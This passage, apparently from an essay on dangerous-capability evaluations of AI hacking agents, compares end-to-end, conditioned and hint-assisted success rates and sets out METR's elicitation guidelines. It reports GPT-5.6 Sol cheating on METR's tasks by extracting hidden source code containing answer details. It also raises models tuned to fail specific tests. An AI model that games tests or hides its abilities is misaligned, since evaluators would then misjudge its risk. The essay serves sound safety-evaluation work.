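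People who ask for an assisted result often have a hypothetical strategy in mind. They want to know how the agent would have done if it hadn't got stuck. The FDA warns that such scenarios need careful wording, because a phrase like "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medicine is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. "If the agent hadn't got stuck" is just as vague. It could mean that the evaluator carried the agent past the obstacle, that the network didn't contain the obstacle, or that a more capable model found its own way past it. A more capable model would probably be better at the later steps too, so its success rate could be higher than the assisted result.

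The guideline also notes that a patient's inability to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence that the patient couldn't have had a good outcome. Similarly, an agent that can't find a service may have failed for the same reason that it would fail later in the task. This is a reason not to treat every early failure as an accident that only kept the evaluation from measuring the agent's later performance.

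Technical faults need their own rule. Zhang lists them among the intercurrent events, but the guideline separates events that change what an outcome means from data that are missing, for example because the trial ended. A server crash seems closer to missing data if it had nothing to do with the agent, but closer to a failure if the agent caused it by filling up the disk. In the table, the end-to-end result leaves out two crashed runs, and counting them as failures would lower it from 70% to 68%. The difference would be larger in an experiment with less reliable equipment.

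Even in medicine, researchers haven't settled how to apply all of this. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) lists topics in the guideline that still needed clarification six years after it was completed.

### Zhang's axes and checklist

Zhang adapts these ideas to studies that give agents tools or skills, and describes each study along six axes: what differs between the conditions, which tasks or states it covers, the outcome, the budget, the summary measure, and the assumptions under which the result is causal. The guideline's five attributes do not list the budget or the assumptions separately.

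The budget matters because help often changes how much computation an agent uses. Hajimiri and colleagues, whose work Zhang reviews, allowed an ordinary web agent 15 steps instead of 10 and shortened its page descriptions. Overall, this agent matched or beat three methods that give an agent extra knowledge while it works, often with fewer tokens. Those methods may still be worth using as they are, because a comparison without equal budgets correctly measures the combined effect of the added knowledge and any extra computation, but it can't show that the knowledge was a better use of computation than a few more steps.

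Of the ten items on Zhang's checklist, the most useful for an experiment with hints cover what the agent sees in each condition, how many runs each task gets, whether paired runs share a seed or a saved state, and how many tokens and calls each condition used. If the help is optional, Zhang also wants researchers to report how often agents used it, with separate results for runs where they did and runs where they didn't. Another item covers how the researchers prepared the material and whether prior exposure to the tasks shaped it. In Memphis, readers would learn from this item that Ahmed and Khalil had fitted their note to one of the two models.

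The checklist also warns against counting the tasks on which help seems to do harm. Suppose a hint has no effect, and an agent succeeds half the time on every task with or without it. If the evaluator runs each task three times in each condition, the runs with the hint will have fewer successes on about 34% of the tasks by chance. Adding tasks makes that 34% more precise but no closer to the true figure of zero. Running each task more times helps, as does reporting a range for the share of tasks that got worse.

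The checklist shows what the researchers compared, but not whether the help did part of what they wanted to test. An evaluator could complete every item for a run in which the agent received the value just before using it, and still call the result a test of memory. To avoid this, the evaluator also needs a list of target skills and access skills, preferably written before the first run. On Cooling Tower, an evaluator testing industrial skill would list breaking into the office network as an access skill and operating the control equipment as a target skill. An evaluator testing the ability to attack a plant from the office network would list both as target skills, and an agent that started at the control equipment would have skipped one of them.

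## Which result should count when a safety decision depends on it?

Developers and governments use evaluations to decide whether to release a model, who may use it, and which safeguards it needs before release. These decisions usually depend on whether the model can do something dangerous on its own.

One unassisted success, achieved without cheating, is enough to show that a model can do the whole task alone at least some of the time. An assisted success doesn't show this, because the model might never have got past the obstacle by itself. If a model completes an attack only after the evaluator names the vulnerable service, the result supports only the narrower claim that the model can complete the attack when given the name.

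It is much harder to show that a model *can't* do something, because the claim covers every way in which people might use it. Failures in one setup show at most that the success rate is low in that setup. If an agent fails all of $n$ independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent fails every one of its independent attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 14% after 20 attempts and 3% after 100. It takes 299 straight failures to bring the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

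Even then, the limit holds only for the same model, scaffold and budget, with no help. A user might tell the agent which service to try, another developer might write a better scaffold, or the next model might not need either. (On Cooling Tower, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded about a month after the first one had failed.)

Helping an agent is therefore more useful for testing a claim that it can't do a task than for showing that it can. If an agent still fails after the evaluator has removed the obvious obstacles, a user who removes the same obstacles will probably not get much further. The evaluator still needs unassisted runs because a hint can make a model perform worse, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

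### How much a record of failures can rule out

A real attacker can usually try more than once. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what zero recorded successes imply about a long series of attempts. The answer depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

They apply their method to results that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Each of two early Gemini models made ten unguided runs from a prepared start at each of a task's four milestones, and failed all 40. Suppose a decision-maker will accept at most a 1% chance that the agent ever completes the task, and wants 97.5% confidence in that limit. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, 40 failures are enough to support that limit for a series of 185 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps each milestone it has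 passed, the same 40 failures support it for only 10 attempts.

An agent that always goes back to the beginning needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress needs only four in total. For a small success rate $p$ at each milestone and a large number of attempts $B$, the chances of finishing are roughly

$$Bp^4 \quad \text{(back to the beginning)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^4}{24} \quad \text{(progress kept)},$$

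as long as both results are small. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that always goes back to the beginning has about a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts, but an agent that keeps its progress will almost certainly finish.

An attacker whose attack on a network fails keeps some progress if a stolen password still works. But if a defender notices the failure and resets all the passwords, the attacker has to start over.

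Both figures also hold only if the agent has no other route to the goal and its chance of passing a milestone never rises above the rate in the evaluator's prepared starts, whatever has happened before. The model of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allows for user guidance only if it doesn't push the success rate above that limit, but a hint that works would push it higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the evaluator's runs don't test whether this limit holds, so even the figure of 10 attempts may be too high for an agent with a helpful user.

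### Giving priority to end-to-end results

Højmark and colleagues compared several ways of estimating success on a whole task and advised against using any method except full runs for critical decisions. Full runs require the fewest assumptions because the evaluator doesn't have to choose a gate, write a hint or build a starting state, and the agent can take any route it finds. A success is also easy to interpret, because the agent has done the whole task.

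The warning applies to estimates of *unassisted* success, which the milestone method and expert best-of-N often greatly underestimate. An evaluator who reports a 70% success rate and states that the model had a hint isn't making the same mistake. The safety decision may well depend on what the model can do for someone who has the hint.

The main objection to counting full runs is that they provide little information when the agent always fails. A model that lacks one easily available fact and a model that lacks every necessary skill both score zero. More runs only slowly lower the upper limit on the agent's success rate. In AISI's December tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $429 per solve. At that price, the 2,995 runs needed for a limit of 0.1% would cost about $1.3 million. They still wouldn't show how the model would perform if someone supplied the missing fact.

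### Reporting the conditioned result as well

Shao and colleagues see the two results as complementary and argue that anyone making a claim about a specific ability should consider both.

Suppose that two models have the same end-to-end result, each completing an attack in 5 of 100 runs. Model A reaches the gate in only 5 runs and finishes all of them, while Model B reaches it in 95 runs and finishes 5. A leaked map of the network could make A far more dangerous but would hardly help B. A developer might therefore test A with such a map and watch B for improvement in the later steps.

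However, the conditioned result is least reliable when few runs reach the gate, which is often when it matters most for a safety decision. Model A's 5 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and the five runs may have had unusually easy instances. If no run had reached the gate, the evaluator could not have estimated the later ability, and the decision-maker would have had to decide without that estimate.

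### Helping the agent on purpose

The third position is that evaluators should remove some obstacles so that they don't underestimate the risk. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues for this in its guidelines on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Other people could train the model further if someone steals it or the developer publishes it. Even if the developer keeps control of the model, many users will try many approaches, and it is hard to predict what clever prompting can achieve. A developer could also have adjusted a model so that it fails the specific tests but keeps most of the underlying ability.

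The guidelines limit how much help the agent can get. Evaluators first improve the agent on a separate set of practice tasks, then sort the remaining failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A simple fix would work on almost any task | The scaffold accidentally cuts off the instructions | Correct it |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it, after trying to fix it on the practice tasks |
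| Tradeoff | A fix is easy here but might cause problems on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Correct it, or fix what is possible on the practice tasks and leave the rest |

METR gives evaluators three ways to correct a spurious failure. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the failure by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. The choice can change the score substantially. Suppose 8 of 20 runs end immediately because the model refuses, and 6 of the other 12 succeed. The uncorrected score is 30%. Counting the refusals as successes raises it to 70%. If the evaluator instead removes the cause of the refusals and reruns those 8, and they succeed at the same rate as the other 12, the score is 50%.

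Counting a failed run as a success assumes that the agent would have met no further obstacle. This is reasonable for a failure at the very end, such as a correct answer in the wrong format, but not for a refusal at the start of a long attack. Evaluators who want a cautious upper estimate could still count both as successes, as long as they label the result as an upper estimate in the report.

#### When is a missing hint a spurious failure?

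Under these guidelines, a model's lack of knowledge counts as spurious if the evaluator could fix it by adding the same text to every task's prompt, such as today's date or an explanation of the tools. If the model needs a fact or hint about one particular task, the lack of knowledge counts as real.

Shao and colleagues' message described the services in one task, so under this rule evaluators shouldn't use it to correct the final score. They could instead give agents general advice to check which protocol a service uses before logging in. If that advice worked equally well, the same failures would count as spurious.

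The classification is also uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash's repeated SSH logins may only partly fit METR's description of a spurious failure. They match one of METR's examples, an agent that keeps choosing the same unhelpful action. However, METR also expects non-specialists to be able to detect and correct such failures. Anyone can see the repetition, but knowing what the agent should do instead requires some understanding of networks. Two careful evaluators could therefore classify the same failure differently and report different scores.

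METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as expected. It also acknowledged that finding and correcting failures during the final test may take a lot of work.

#### How much help is too much?

The main objection to deliberate help is that an evaluator can keep adding it until any model passes. At the extreme, a hint contains the complete solution and the agent only has to copy it, so success provides almost no evidence that the model is dangerous.

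To limit the risk that hints inflate a model's result, the evaluator can fix the hints before the test and give the same ones to an older model known to be harmless. If the older model also passes, the hints probably account for most of the tested model's success. METR recommends a similar check, in which evaluators apply their whole procedure to a reference model and see whether its score is reasonable.

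How much a result obtained with a hint should count also depends partly on how easily an attacker could find the hint by trial and error. If the hint names one of 20 services, an attacker can start 20 copies of the agent and tell each to examine a different one. This takes about 20 times as much computation but no inside knowledge. If the hint is a random 12-character password, guessing is impractical, and the result with the hint matters mainly for attackers who already have the password.

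Evaluators also need to know what attackers can do without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers, describes two kinds of assessment that address this. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that attackers lack and need to cause serious harm, and the evaluator tests whether the model could provide it. In a threat simulation assessment, people carry out a substantial part of a simulated attack with and without the model, and the evaluator measures how much the model improves their success.

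For a bottleneck assessment, an agent's failure to find a service is reassuring only if attackers would have trouble finding it too. If attackers could find it easily, the evaluator should reveal it to the agent and test the steps that follow. In a threat simulation, real people decide how to help the agent, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess which hints they would give. But a simulation takes far more time and expertise than rerunning an automated test, and the result depends on how well the participants represent real attackers.

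### One model, three time horizons

METR had to choose how to count cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore reported three estimates of the time horizon.

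| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate measures what the model achieves by permitted means. It may understate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the runs where it cheated. The highest estimate counts a stolen answer the same as one the model worked out.

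Discarding the runs in which the model cheated is also conditioning, because cheating, like reaching a gate, happens during a run. If the model cheats mostly on difficult tasks, the remaining runs come mostly from easy ones, so this compromise isn't neutral.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. It cheats on 10 of the easy tasks and solves 81 of the other 90. It cheats on 80 of the hard tasks and solves 10 of the other 20. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 91 out of 200, or 46%. Counting it as success gives 181 out of 200, or 91%. Discarding the runs where the agent cheated gives 91 out of 110, or 83%. If the agent had never cheated, and had solved the same share of each kind of task as it did in its honest runs, it would have solved 140 out of 200, or 70%. Discarding runs makes the score too high because hard tasks are half of the test but only 20 of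 the remaining 110 runs.

A time horizon takes the length of each task into account, so a shift from long tasks to short ones doesn't distort it in quite this way. But tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and the model may cheat most on those it can't solve. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It had few long tasks to begin with, as only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end, compared with 8 times under METR's usual method.

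METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This seems more defensible than choosing whichever time horizon supported the conclusion, but OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores, so the judgement was not fully independent. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result.)

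Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give better evidence. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might also help. Either change would alter the test, so the evaluator would have to report it.

Whether an unintended solution should count also depends on the claim. CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST, gives an example from CVE-Bench, a test of attacks that exploit known software weaknesses. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular weakness to make a server unresponsive, but instead it overwhelmed the server with random data. The run is a failure if the test is meant to show whether GPT-4o can exploit that weakness, but a success if it is meant to show whether GPT-4o can take such a server offline.

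### What evaluators should disclose

Official guidance covers how to record such changes more fully than which result should decide. CAISI invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

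Under the guidance, evaluators who revise their prompts or other parts of a test should document each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results, as well as the settings they tried and rejected. For a hint, this would mean publishing the results with and without it, along with any earlier versions that didn't work. Otherwise, readers can't tell how many hints the evaluator tried before one worked.

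Evaluators should also make these revisions using items that don't count toward the final score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for revisions and the rest for the final test. Otherwise, an evaluator could keep rewriting a hint until it fitted the quirks of a few tasks.

The network's document doesn't settle which result should be the headline. It deals mainly with automatically graded questions and excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It does note that the right method depends on the purpose. Evaluators should keep a prompt fixed if they want to compare how models respond to it, but may need to adapt it if they want to know what a model is capable of.

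Developers have sometimes reported unaided and assisted results separately, so readers can choose which to count. Google DeepMind did this in its 2024 evaluation, as did Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon in their toolkit study. A single score combining both kinds of run would have hidden whether a model could attack alone or needed specialist software.

### No success alone, frequent success with one hint

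Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a model without extra safeguards against hacking. Evaluators run a simulated attack 40 times without help, and the agent never finishes, though two runs reach the gate. The evaluators run the same 40 seeds again with a hint that names the service to examine, and 28 runs finish. No runs finish when a placebo message replaces the hint.

| Policy | Result it relies on | Conclusion |
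|---|---|---|
| End-to-end results first | 0 of 40 finish (upper limit 7%) | The model hasn't shown that it can carry out the attack alone |
| End-to-end and conditioned results together | 0 of 40 finish; 2 reach the gate and neither finishes (upper limit 78% after the gate) | Most failures come early, and the model's later ability is largely unknown |
| Deliberate help | 28 of 40 finish with the hint (70%) | The model can usually complete the attack if someone names the service |
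| METR's 2024 guidelines | 0 of 40, because the hint is specific to one task | The failure is real, unless general advice would also fix it |

These conclusions are compatible because they concern different questions. If the developer's safety policy restricts only models that can attack *without* human help, the end-to-end result is relevant, and the developer might release the model. It should first consider whether an upper limit of 7% on the success rate is low enough, since even a true rate of 1% would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent runs.

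If the policy covers anyone who might use the model, the developer has to estimate how many attackers would know which service to name. Let $q$ be that share and $u$ the unassisted success rate. If the hint works as well for attackers as it did in the test, the average success rate per run is

$$0.70q + u(1-q).$$

If one attacker in ten knows the service, this is between 7% and 13%, depending on where $u$ is between zero and its upper limit. If half of them know it, the range is 35% to 39%, and the unassisted result hardly matters. The 70% is also uncertain, since 28 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 83%.

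Attackers who don't know the service may still guess it. Suppose the network has 20 services, and the scaffold automatically starts one copy of the agent for each. The copy with the right service would finish about 70% of the time, provided the other copies don't interfere. If the defender shuts out the attacker after five failed copies, the right service has a 25% chance of being among those five, and the overall success rate falls to about 18%.

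The evaluators can test this directly by building the scaffold and running the agent with it on new seeds, without telling the agent which service to choose. If the agent completes the attack without that hint, even an evaluator who accepts only end-to-end results would have to count the success.
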